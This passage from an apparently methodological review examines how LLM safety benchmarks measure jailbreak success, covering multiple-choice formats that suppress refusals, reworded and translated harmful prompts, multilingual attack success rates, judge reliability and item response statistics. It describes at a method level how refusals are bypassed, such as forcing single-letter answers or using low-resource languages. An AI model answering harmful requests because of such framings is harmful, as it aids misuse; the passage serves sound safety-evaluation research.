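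The choice of questions affected the results as much as the format did. Claude Sonnet 4's highest attack success rate in any format was 5.7% on human-written questions, but between 57% and 99.7% on questions written by language models, depending on which model wrote them. Claude looked safer than GPT-5-mini on the human-written questions but less safe on all three machine-written sets. On the hardest set, nearly every model had a highest rate of 99% or more, so the set could not be used to rank most of them.

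Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. With the options removed, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. With the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, both models almost never refused. They chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused without the options as on the others. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows, but doesn't show whether the model would share that knowledge when asked an open-ended question.

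The instruction to reply with a letter mattered more than the answer options. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the estimated probability of a refusal was still about 50% with the options but no instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 5%. Qwen showed a similar pattern on a smaller set of questions.

Measurements inside the models suggest that refusing and choosing a letter compete. In open questions, the tendency to refuse builds up gradually through the network, but in multiple choice the model selects a letter within a few layers and the tendency to refuse does not appear. When Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten components of Llama that contributed most to the choice of letter, the probability of refusal rose from under 1% to 5%. This supports the explanation but accounts for only a small part of the effect, and the same intervention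 did not restore refusals in Qwen.

A letter alone tells the user little, so a model that answers a multiple-choice item with one has not necessarily become dangerous. Epifantsev and colleagues count such a reply as a failure to refuse, while Chen and colleagues do not count it as harm. Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, but their rates are not comparable.

### Different wordings of one request

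A benchmark usually words each request in one way. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how much the wording affects safety results. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original wording and in four others, two of which included some Chinese. No wording was worst for every model. Of the 20 comparisons with the original, six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers with the new wording.

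However, the wordings produced unsafe answers to different requests. The table compares the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in the original wording with the share that drew one in at least one of the five wordings.

| Model | Original wording | Any of five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% |
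| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% |

On average, a single wording revealed only about 53% of the requests that a model answered unsafely under at least one of the five wordings, with a range from 37% to 68% across the models. Adding more wordings could only lower this figure. The original wording alone revealed about 58%.

Random variation between attempts does not explain why five wordings revealed more unsafe answers than one wording did. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times for two of the models at temperature zero and found no additional unsafe answers. Results for the five wordings were also far from independent. Five independent tests with the same failure rates would have drawn unsafe answers to between 26% and 58% of the requests, well above the actual figures.

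For most models, the wording changes which requests they fail more than how many. Pooling the wordings does change the order of the models, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third worst to worst. It fails only ten more of the 370 requests than DeepSeek V3, which could be chance. The two Gemini models were equal in the original wording, and the gap between them after pooling is less likely to be chance.

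Whether a change to the test makes a model look safer can also depend on whether one counts refusals or harmful answers. When the requests were translated into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often (58.6% of the time instead of 71.4%), but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that the study cut answers off at 256 tokens, perhaps before some of them reached the harmful part.

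Models also refused at least one rewording of 6% to 18% of the harmless XSTest prompts they had answered in the original wording. They gave an unsafe answer to at least one rewording of 5% to 13% of the harmful requests they had originally handled safely. The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the harmless and harmful requests covered different topics, but they suggest that rewording makes models less consistent overall rather than specifically less safe.

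## The same prompts in different languages

A translated item is equivalent to the original if equally safe models are equally likely to respond safely to both versions. In other words, the item has no differential item functioning (DIF) between the two languages. An item can fail this test in three ways:

- The translation is wrong. One English prompt in the MultiJail benchmark asks how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali version asks how to warm one.
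- The translation is right, but the request poses a different threat to its new readers. Asking for a stranger's Social Security number suggests identity theft to an American, but some countries have no equivalent number.
- The prompt works as intended, but the judge misreads the response. A judge that is better at English than at Swahili might miss harmful details in a Swahili reply.

A wrong translation, a judge that mislabels responses, and a correct translation that poses a different threat can each change the attack success rate (ASR), even if the model is equally safe in both languages. The first needs a corrected translation and the second a different judge, but the third may need a new prompt.

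### The early finding

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. They used Google Translate and then paid professional translators to correct the results in two rounds. Both teams found that models gave unsafe responses more often when prompted in languages other than English.

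| Benchmark and model | English | Average of other languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, ChatGPT | 0.6% | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| MultiJail, GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| XSafety, ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| XSafety, PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XSafety, Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | 81.6% |

In MultiJail, models gave harmful responses about three times as often in low-resource languages (those with little training text) as in high-resource ones. The usual explanation is that models learn many languages in initial training but learn to refuse mostly in English.

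In these early data, the effect of language depended on whether the prompt included a jailbreak. When Deng and colleagues added one, ChatGPT's ASR was 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% in the other languages. Switching from English to another language raised the log-odds of an unsafe response by about 2.9 without the jailbreak but only 0.5 with it. The 2.9 estimate is imprecise because ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to only two of the 315 English prompts without a jailbreak. The jailbreak itself was always in English, so the "non-English" jailbreak prompts were partly English.

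The judging was a weak point in both studies. Both teams translated the responses into English with Google Translate and had a language model judge the translations. Deng and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people, but those people read the same translations, so the check couldn't reveal translation errors. In XSafety, people found 88.5% of 1,400 verdicts correct. The 11.5% error rate is larger than the 7-point gap between ChatGPT's results in English and Chinese, and it covers all ten languages together, so errors may have been more common in some than in others.

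### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues set out to find why a model fails more often in one language than in another. They sent each of MultiJail's 3,150 prompts ten times to 61 configurations of commercial models, which gave 1.9 million responses. Their equation, introduced in the section on differential item functioning, gives the logit of a safe response as

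α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

θ is the configuration's safety in English, and δ is how much its safety changes in the other language. The prompt has difficulty β in English and discrimination α. The other language adds γ to the difficulty of every prompt, and τ is this prompt's DIF in that language.

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. A positive τ means models respond unsafely more often than the other terms predict.

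Different combinations of δ, γ and τ can fit the responses equally well, so Zhang and colleagues needed further assumptions. One is that τ is very close to zero for the 40 anchor prompts described earlier. They first tried to find anchors by purification, but it eliminated every prompt with a safety rate between 5% and 95%, because few prompts behave alike in all ten languages.

The remaining 275 prompts got a *horseshoe prior*, a probability distribution with a tall peak at zero and long tails. It pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few become large if the data strongly support them, so it assumes that DIF is sparse. If most Swahili prompts are harder by a similar amount, the prior favors attributing that shift to the language or model terms rather than to τ.

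Zhang and colleagues tested the anchor selection on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half of the prompts had DIF, split equally between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors had it. When all of the DIF made prompts harder, 60% of the anchors had it, which is worse than choosing at random. In a third simulation, which copied the mix of directions and sizes estimated from the real responses, 27% of the anchors had DIF. But those estimates depend on the anchors, so the third simulation can show only that the method is self-consistent.

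### Models that are least safe in English

Contrary to the early finding, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest attack success rate (ASR) in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would suggest.

English was the worst language for 22 of 61 configurations, compared with about six if every language were equally likely to be the worst. But configurations of the same model behave almost alike, so the 22 are far from independent. With one configuration per model, English was worst for 6 of 16, where chance would give one or two. The evidence for a reversal is therefore good, but it comes from a few developers.

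Grok might look safer in other languages only because it misunderstands the prompts. To check this, the team used GPT-4.1 mini to flag Grok responses that showed signs of incomprehension, then removed them.

| Language | Misunderstood | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
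| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Misunderstanding explains almost none of the difference. The team also read 300 prompts and responses from the affected models and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in low-resource languages.

Another possibility is that the prompts work best in their original language. MultiJail's prompts come from English, but Zhang and colleagues found the same number of reversals on XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations. XSafety is better evidence on this point than they suggest. They describe its prompts as English in origin, but Wang and colleagues took 13 of its 14 parts from a Chinese benchmark.

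However, some of the reversals on XSafety came from different models, as eight GPT configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations left it. Being least safe in English therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and prompts rather than on the developer alone.

Ranking the configurations by θ instead of overall ASR moved 43% of them by at least ten places. The θ scores describe safety in English, while the overall ASR averages ten languages. Within each language, the ASR ranking and the model's ranking agreed closely, so much of the movement comes from this difference in language coverage rather than from correcting for unfair items.

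### Prompts with gaps of their own

Zhang and colleagues counted a prompt as harder in a language if its τ was larger than the size of γ, the language's overall effect. By this measure, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. However, the threshold varies by language because γ does. When the languages are ranked by the average absolute value of τ instead, Javanese still comes first (0.89), but Swahili (0.60) is sixth of nine, behind Korean (0.78) and Vietnamese (0.65), among others. The result for Javanese is therefore more robust than the one for Swahili.

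A typical gap changes the odds of an unsafe response by a factor of about 3.5. This is e^(2.72 × 0.46), where 2.72 is the average discrimination and 0.46 is the median size of τ.

Predictions of held-out responses suggest that the gaps are more than noise. The table gives the AUC of the predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Held-out responses | Without τ | With τ |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.887 | 0.939 |
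| One developer's models | 0.807 | 0.834 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The first row is the easiest test, since the training data usually include responses to the same prompt from the same model at another setting. The second row is more informative, and it shows that the gap estimated from some developers' models helps predict how another developer's models respond, though looking up each prompt's safety rate in that language did better, with an AUC of 0.863. In the third row τ cannot help, because estimating a prompt's gap in a language requires responses in that language.

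The list of worst prompts also depends on using English as the reference. When the team refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps had an average overlap (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) of 0.38, so two lists typically shared about 55 of their 100 entries, compared with three or four by chance. Some change is unavoidable because the gaps are measured relative to the reference language. If only the Bengali version of a prompt is defective, it looks unusually hard when English is the reference, but the versions in other languages look unusually easy when Bengali is the reference. The number of configurations that are least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22 across the refits.

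### Translation and culture

Translation quality explained little of the overall variation in τ. Three of the four automatic quality measures correlated significantly with τ, but the correlations were only about −0.10, which corresponds to 1% of the variance. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

Bad translations can still seriously damage individual prompts. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, a total of 11%, although MultiJail's target was a pass rate above 97%. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. Only 4% of translations were that bad, so they could not account for much of the overall variance. The 1% may also be too low, since the automatic measures agreed only weakly with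 the native speakers, with correlations from 0.09 for Chinese to 0.29 for Bengali.

Among the largest gaps, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations where they would expect two by chance. Besides the example of the car that a user wants to warm, a question about selling drugs to children became one about medicine in Bengali, and a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it in Chinese. These errors make a request look more innocent, so models are more willing to answer, but the benchmark still treats the prompt as an attack. These prompts had more unsafe verdicts than expected from their English versions, so mistranslation can make a model look less safe in a language than it is.

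Zhang and colleagues report that gaps are largest for theft, property crime and weapons, and suggest that models transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones. The result for theft depends heavily on the hot-wiring prompt. Among the 100 largest gaps, 18 involve theft, and at least eight of those are this prompt in different languages. The 18 average 4.0, but without those eight the average falls to about 2.1, slightly below that for discrimination. Weapons still stand out, with an average of 2.7. Language and type of harm together explain only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of it is specific to individual prompts.

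Native speakers looked for cultural differences in 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to things specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the new language. This suggests that culture matters, but the native speakers did not examine prompts with small gaps in the same way. If mismatches are just as common in those prompts, they would not explain the large gaps. Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible cause.

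### Judges across languages

Errors by the judge could also produce these gaps. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and two people checked 300 of its verdicts. One agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%. But the sample included only 30 verdicts per language, and for seven of the ten languages the team relied on English originals or Google Translate rather than native speakers.

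They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 9,450 responses as well. Judges disagreed more often about prompts with large gaps, but the correlation was only 0.10. The judges disagreed 17.7% of the time on the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% on the rest. Judge error therefore probably explains some individual gaps but not most of them. The Javanese result deserves the most caution, because Javanese had both the largest gaps and the least agreement between judges.

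Since 2023, some researchers have stopped translating responses before judging them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that judging the original text was more accurate. Native speakers also labeled 100 responses in each of nine languages for that paper. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for English and 0.70 for Bengali. Comparing a judge with human labels is a less precise test in languages where people agree less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that skip such checks. One study used its judge on Arabic, but its evidence that the judge was reliable came from English.

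Counting invalid responses differently can change the attack success rate (ASR) more than switching judges does. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on MultiJail. In Swahili, GPT-4o judged 88 responses safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The ASR is 41% if the invalid responses count as failed attacks and 59% if they are left out. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the two figures are 42% and 55%. English had almost no invalid responses, so how they are counted changes the comparison between languages. Zhang and colleagues left out invalid responses, but had so few that this hardly affects their results.

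Government-backed AI institutes and offices have relied more on human judgment. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. They gave two open models prompts in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable, and a language model judged them separately.

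Results in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results when measured by the human labels. The automatic judge disagreed with the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These discrepancies are about as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

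Japanese is not a low-resource language, so the amount of training text doesn't fully determine how well a judge works. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that automatic judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the same network's later exercise on AI agents. Differences in manners may also affect judging. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct no, so a search for fixed refusal phrases could easily miss them.

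Human labels are also hard to compare across languages. Each institute labeled between one and three languages, most languages had few annotators, and people sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. A stricter team in one country would make the models look less safe in its language. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, which suggests that annotator strictness was not the main cause.

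### Translated mathematics and knowledge tests

Questions with one correct answer help to show how much translation alone can change an item, because they avoid most disputes about how to judge responses and what counts as harm. Dhar and colleagues tested just over 100 open models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general knowledge questions in seven.

Averaged over the languages other than English, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions tested for differential item functioning (DIF) differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.1 logits for mathematics and 1.5 for knowledge. Swahili had the highest share of these differences for knowledge, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics, at 63%.

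The order of difficulty was nevertheless fairly stable across languages. The rank correlation of item difficulties between two languages averaged about 0.5 on both tests, while that of item discriminations averaged only 0.10. Noise does not explain the low correlation for discriminations. When the team estimated discriminations for the mathematics problems from two separate halves of the models in one language, the estimates correlated at 0.61. Correcting for this noise would raise 0.10 only to about 0.14. Whether a question separates strong models from weak ones in English is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it does so in Thai.

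The equation that Zhang and colleagues used gives each prompt one discrimination for all languages, which in factor analysis terms means that it assumes equal loadings. Their data give reason to doubt this assumption. Logistic regression showed non-uniform DIF, in which discrimination differs between languages, in an average of three of nine languages for the anchor prompts and between five and six for the other prompts they considered. If discrimination does differ, some of what the equation attributes to τ or δ may be a difference between languages in how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

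The 48% and 32% are not comparable with the 44% for Javanese safety prompts, so they don't show that safety items translate about as well as mathematics. Dhar and colleagues counted statistically significant shifts in either direction, without using a prior that pulls shifts towards zero. Zhang and colleagues used a prior that shrank most of the gaps, then counted only prompts that were harder than in English by more than a threshold that varies with the language. A sparse prior lowers the number of large gaps even when the responses are the same, and a significance test flags more items as the number of models grows, even if the shifts stay the same size.

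The mathematics and knowledge figures could also be too high. Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF with the one-parameter model, which can flag items just because their discriminations differ. A fair comparison would fit the same statistical model to both kinds of data, with the same prior and the same rule for choosing anchors. It would also use the same language models. Dhar and colleagues tested only open models below 20 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues tested only closed ones.

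### Prompts written for one place

Better translation cannot solve every problem with a translated benchmark, because the right answer can depend on the country as well as the language. In the joint test, one Cantonese prompt asked the model to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, to test respect for copyright. The translation was accurate, but Canadian reviewers found the request harmless in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so a model that refused it would have been too cautious. The reviewers had to translate for Hong Kong readers and then judge responses by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

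Several recent benchmarks start from local harms. *BabelSafe* (2026) draws its rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats French in France and French in Canada as separate settings. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), LinguaSafe combines translated prompts, prompts adapted to a culture, and prompts written by native speakers.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries. Its authors include members of South Korea's AI safety institute. Language models drafted the prompts in the local language, and two native speakers per country helped select the underlying requests. Half of the topics are specific to the country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that Korean tenants pay in place of rent. The table shows the ASR for some of the models tested.

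| Model | United States | Spain | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

No single adjustment for each country would make these columns comparable, because the UAE prompts are the hardest in the table for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 but the easiest for Llama. Grok is safest on the American prompts, which are in English, but English was the worst language for every Grok configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested. Differences between the Grok versions or between the prompts could explain this.

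The countries may differ in language, culture or the quality of their attacks. Choi and colleagues say they cannot separate language from country because each country has only one language. They also kept only attacks that had worked on one of three test models. If those models were easier to attack in Arabic, for example, the benchmark would include weaker Arabic attacks.

They also tested 27 models developed for particular countries, and several had a low ASR because they failed to engage with the prompt. Of seven such models with an ASR below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent responses than real refusals. The leading international models almost never responded that way. For small local models, ASR is therefore a poor measure of safety without a count of unusable responses.

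Writing prompts locally avoids translation errors and makes the threats realistic, but it leaves no matched items for DIF tests. If the Korean and Spanish prompts don't correspond to each other, researchers can't check whether a given item is harder in one language. They could in principle link the two sets through the models that answer both, but only by assuming that each model is equally safe in both languages, which is usually what they want to find out.

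Researchers could combine local prompts with a smaller set of requests that mean the same everywhere, and have native speakers confirm that they do. The shared requests could serve as anchors for comparing results across languages, and the local ones would show how models handle threats that no translated benchmark contains. To separate the effects of language and country, researchers would also need to compare countries that share a language. Choi and colleagues suggest Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

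## How far the statistics can be trusted with few, related models

Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) and tests for differential item functioning (DIF) for exams that thousands of people take. Safety benchmarks usually have far more items than models taking them. The HarmBench data cover 398 items and 81 language models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had over 5,000 items and at most 192 models. Capability benchmarks often have more items than models too. Stanford AIMS Lab cites LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 1,055 problems and results for 72 models.

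Adding items makes the estimate of a model's trait more precise, but it does little to improve the estimates for existing items, because each new item has its own difficulty and discrimination to estimate. The HarmBench data contain about 32,000 responses, but only 81 per item. The table shows the approximate standard error of an item's difficulty, in logits, if all the models had the same known trait level.

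| Number of models | Item that 50% pass | Item that 95% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 81 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

DIF below about 0.43 logits is usually labeled negligible. With 81 models, the standard error for an item that 95% of them pass is larger than that.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how badly such data affect the results. They used item response theory (IRT) models to simulate responses based on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when their traits were not normally distributed. Because the simulated responses came from IRT models, these problems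 arise even when the theory is correct.

The HarmBench study may contain a real example. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the faster methods, and started each fit from 20 random points. In all five splits of the data, even the best start gave the implausibly poor one-trait 2PL result described earlier.

Preston Botter, a co-author of that study, sets out eight open problems in *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026). Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as limits on their own work. Two concern whether an IRT model has recovered the right item parameters. Good predictions alone do not establish this, especially when some scores are rare and the language models are related. The third concerns DIF in small groups of related language models, where it is unclear whether separate item estimates, anchors and stated uncertainties can be trusted.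 Stewart and colleagues add that simple tests such as Mantel-Haenszel have this problem too.

Difficulties and model rankings seem more robust than discriminations. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) simulated coding leaderboards with roughly 27 to 54 agents and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, and the estimated abilities at 0.99. This is a favorable case, because the simulated abilities were normally distributed and the Rasch-type model used has no discriminations to estimate. But on real results for 166 agents and the 473 tasks that some but not all of them solved, abilities from the Rasch model and the 2PL correlated at 0.995. A ranking of models on a long benchmark can therefore be sound even if many of the discriminations are wrong.

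### Estimates that run to extremes

Suppose 80 models answer an item and only the least safe one fails it. The item separates that model perfectly from the rest, so a 2PL fits better the higher its discrimination is set, and the discrimination estimate grows without limit. The failure may have nothing to do with safety. If 400 items each had one failure, and every model was equally likely to be the one that failed, about five items would look perfectly discriminating by chance. An analyst selecting the most informative items would choose those five first.

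Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by randomly splitting their models in half and fitting the 2PL to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On average over ten splits, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

The remedy was *regularization*, which uses prior distributions to pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. With separate priors on each item's discrimination and intercept, retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

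This is an improvement, but retention is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would give 100% retention and remove every real difference between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests the priors were not that strong. The random halves are a bigger concern, because models from the same developer can fall into both. An item that separates one developer's models from all others would then look discriminating in both halves.

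The HarmBench results also suggest that letting discrimination vary between items adds little with so few models. It lowered log-loss by only 0.005 once the request types had separate traits, much less than separating the traits did. The evidence for several traits is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular item discriminates well between models.

### Related models

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and many open models are modified versions of others. Ten such models provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If n respondents come in groups of m, and a share r of the variation between respondents is between groups, the effective sample size for an average is

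n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The multilingual study covered 61 configurations of 16 models, or about 3.8 per model. If 90% of the variation is between models, they give about as much information as 17 independent configurations. If 50% is between models, they give about as much as 25. The developers' shared methods would reduce both figures further.

Collecting more replies from the same models is no substitute for testing more models. Suppose the chance of a safe response to an item averages 50% across models, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With one reply from each of 16 independent models, the standard error of the item's pass rate is 12.5 points. Ten replies from each model would lower it to 8.1 points, and infinitely many would lower it only to 7.5, while one reply from each of 48 independent models would lower it to 7.2. Repeated replies still help show how a particular model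 behaves and separate its random variation from DIF.

Response probabilities could provide some of the same information as repeated replies. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an IRT method that uses these probabilities alongside pass-or-fail answers. Its simulations vary the number of respondents and check whether the stated standard errors match how much the item estimates actually vary. That check matters here because more precise responses do not make the respondents less related.

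Zheng and Yang deal with related models more directly. Their five capability benchmarks had results for 1,823 to 5,000 models, but they used at most five models per family from each organization to estimate DIF. To compare rankings, they kept only one, which left 204 to 673 models. They also split the data by organization, so a result from one half could not be confirmed in the other half by models from the same organization.

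The DIF results partly held up under this stricter test. The typical correlation between the two halves' estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across the benchmarks. Among the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, between 32% and 39% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. DIF between model families therefore seems to be real, but even with hundreds of models, the items that have it can't be identified reliably.

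A rough calculation suggests that the distinction between copyright and direct dangerous requests would also remain clear if the 81 models carried only as much information as 30 independent ones. The 95% interval for the direct trait's correlation would then be about 0.11 to 0.70 with the copyright trait and 0.59 to 0.89 with the embedded trait. It is less certain whether embedded requests measure a separate trait.

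Items and judges can also be related. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which evaluates open-ended answers, warns that scores based on the same answer may depend on each other even after accounting for the trait being measured. It also warns that language-model judges share training data, so their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are.

### What a lack of flags can show

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They describe their minimum of eight models per developer as a practical rule, not a validated sample size. They set the strict threshold for flags by simulating 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and recording the largest test statistic in each.

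A rough calculation suggests that such a test can miss even large DIF. Suppose an item has an odds ratio of 1.9 between equally safe models from the two developers, which is just enough to count as large. With pass rates near 50%, a test of that one item at the 5% level would detect the difference about one time in seven. After a standard correction for 398 tests, the item would be flagged only if the pass rates differed by roughly 70 percentage points. Stewart and colleagues' simulated threshold may be somewhat less strict, but sorting the models into trait bands also reduces power somewhat.

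For the same reason, the lack of flags between open and closed models is only weak evidence that HarmBench's items work alike in both groups. Even if the 81 models were evenly divided, an item would need a difference of about 40 points to be flagged.

Showing that an item is invariant requires an interval narrow enough to exclude meaningful differential item functioning (DIF). For an item with a 50% pass rate and an estimated DIF of exactly zero, this would take about 170 independent models from each developer. No developer has released that many unrelated models, so proving that a single item works the same way for two developers' models is not feasible in practice.

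Pooling the items gives more power to detect DIF. Suppose DIF varies across the 398 items with a standard deviation of 0.64 logits. The variance of the item estimates would then be about 0.96, compared with 0.55 from chance alone. With so many items, chance would rarely change the variance by more than 14%, so an analyst could be confident that DIF exists without knowing which items have it.

On HarmBench, chance would rarely produce more than 29 flags at the looser threshold, but 50 remained after matching on separate traits, so some differences between the developers' models are probably real.

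However, related models could also produce extra flags. The simulations assume that models respond independently given their traits. If 6 of the 21 OpenAI models were near-copies with the same quirk, that quirk alone would change OpenAI's pass rate on an item by 29 points, and the test would count it as six independent pieces of evidence. Simulations that give related models shared quirks would set a fairer threshold.

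### Saturated items

When nearly every model passes an item, it says almost nothing about how the models differ. Under the 2PL, the information an item provides about a model's trait is

a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing. Information is greatest when P is 50%. At 99% it is only 4% of that, so it takes about 25 such items to provide as much information as one well-matched item. An item that every model passes or fails provides none about their order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped these along with unanswered items, which reduced their total from 5,255 to 5,067. Zhang and colleagues considered only prompts with safety rates between 5% and 95% as anchors.

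Saturation can also hide DIF. Suppose the logit of a safe response to an item is 4 in English and 6 in Hindi. That is a very large shift, but the pass rates are 98.2% and 99.8%. Among 80 models, we would expect one or two failures in English and usually none in Hindi. No test could detect the shift from so few failures, so finding no DIF on a saturated benchmark does not show that DIF is absent.

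A saturated benchmark can still reveal that a new model is much less safe than the others. Stewart and colleagues point out that the three datasets they set aside may also work well for weaker models. But these datasets can't rank the current models or show that the items are invariant.

Scoring degrees of harm would give more information per response. *CalibratedRubric* notes that an item's total information across the trait scale equals its discrimination a if it is scored pass or fail, but can reach (L − 1)a with L ordered scores. Using three scores, for refusal, partial help and full compliance, could therefore double the information. But each extra score adds a threshold to estimate, which is hard if few models give partial help. Partly for this reason, Stewart and colleagues kept pass-or-fail scoring even though they had five-point scores.

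### Which models the results describe

A standard error normally describes how much a result would vary between random samples from a population. There is no such population of language models. Researchers test the models they can access, and a developer that releases many versions gets more weight. Stewart and colleagues call their 81 models a convenience sample and limit their conclusions to those models at that time.

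The scale also depends on which models are in the pool. Many analyses set the pool's average trait score to zero, so adding ten very safe models lowers the old models' scores even though their behavior hasn't changed. Keeping the old item parameters fixed would prevent this, as long as the items still work the same way for the new models.

Repeating an analysis with different sets of models shows how much its conclusion depends on which models were included. Zheng and Yang repeated theirs with fewer models per organization, with a different rule for choosing them, without models whose names suggested they were derived from others, and without each of the five model families in turn. Their main result, about the order of nearly tied models, held in the same four of five benchmarks every time, so it is unlikely that one family caused it. They did not test closed models or safety benchmarks,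 so these checks do not show whether the result holds there.

### Mixed models and held-out developers

A *mixed model* can represent the relationships between language models instead of ignoring them. It treats the effects of individual items, language models and developers as draws from distributions and estimates how widely each kind varies. For a safety benchmark, it could be

logit P(safe) = average + developer + model + item + (developer × item)

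The last term is the DIF between developers. Estimating its variance pools evidence from all items. Adding a term for closely related models could keep their shared quirks from being counted as many independent results. Zheng and Yang use a related approach, with a penalty that pulls each family's DIF towards zero.

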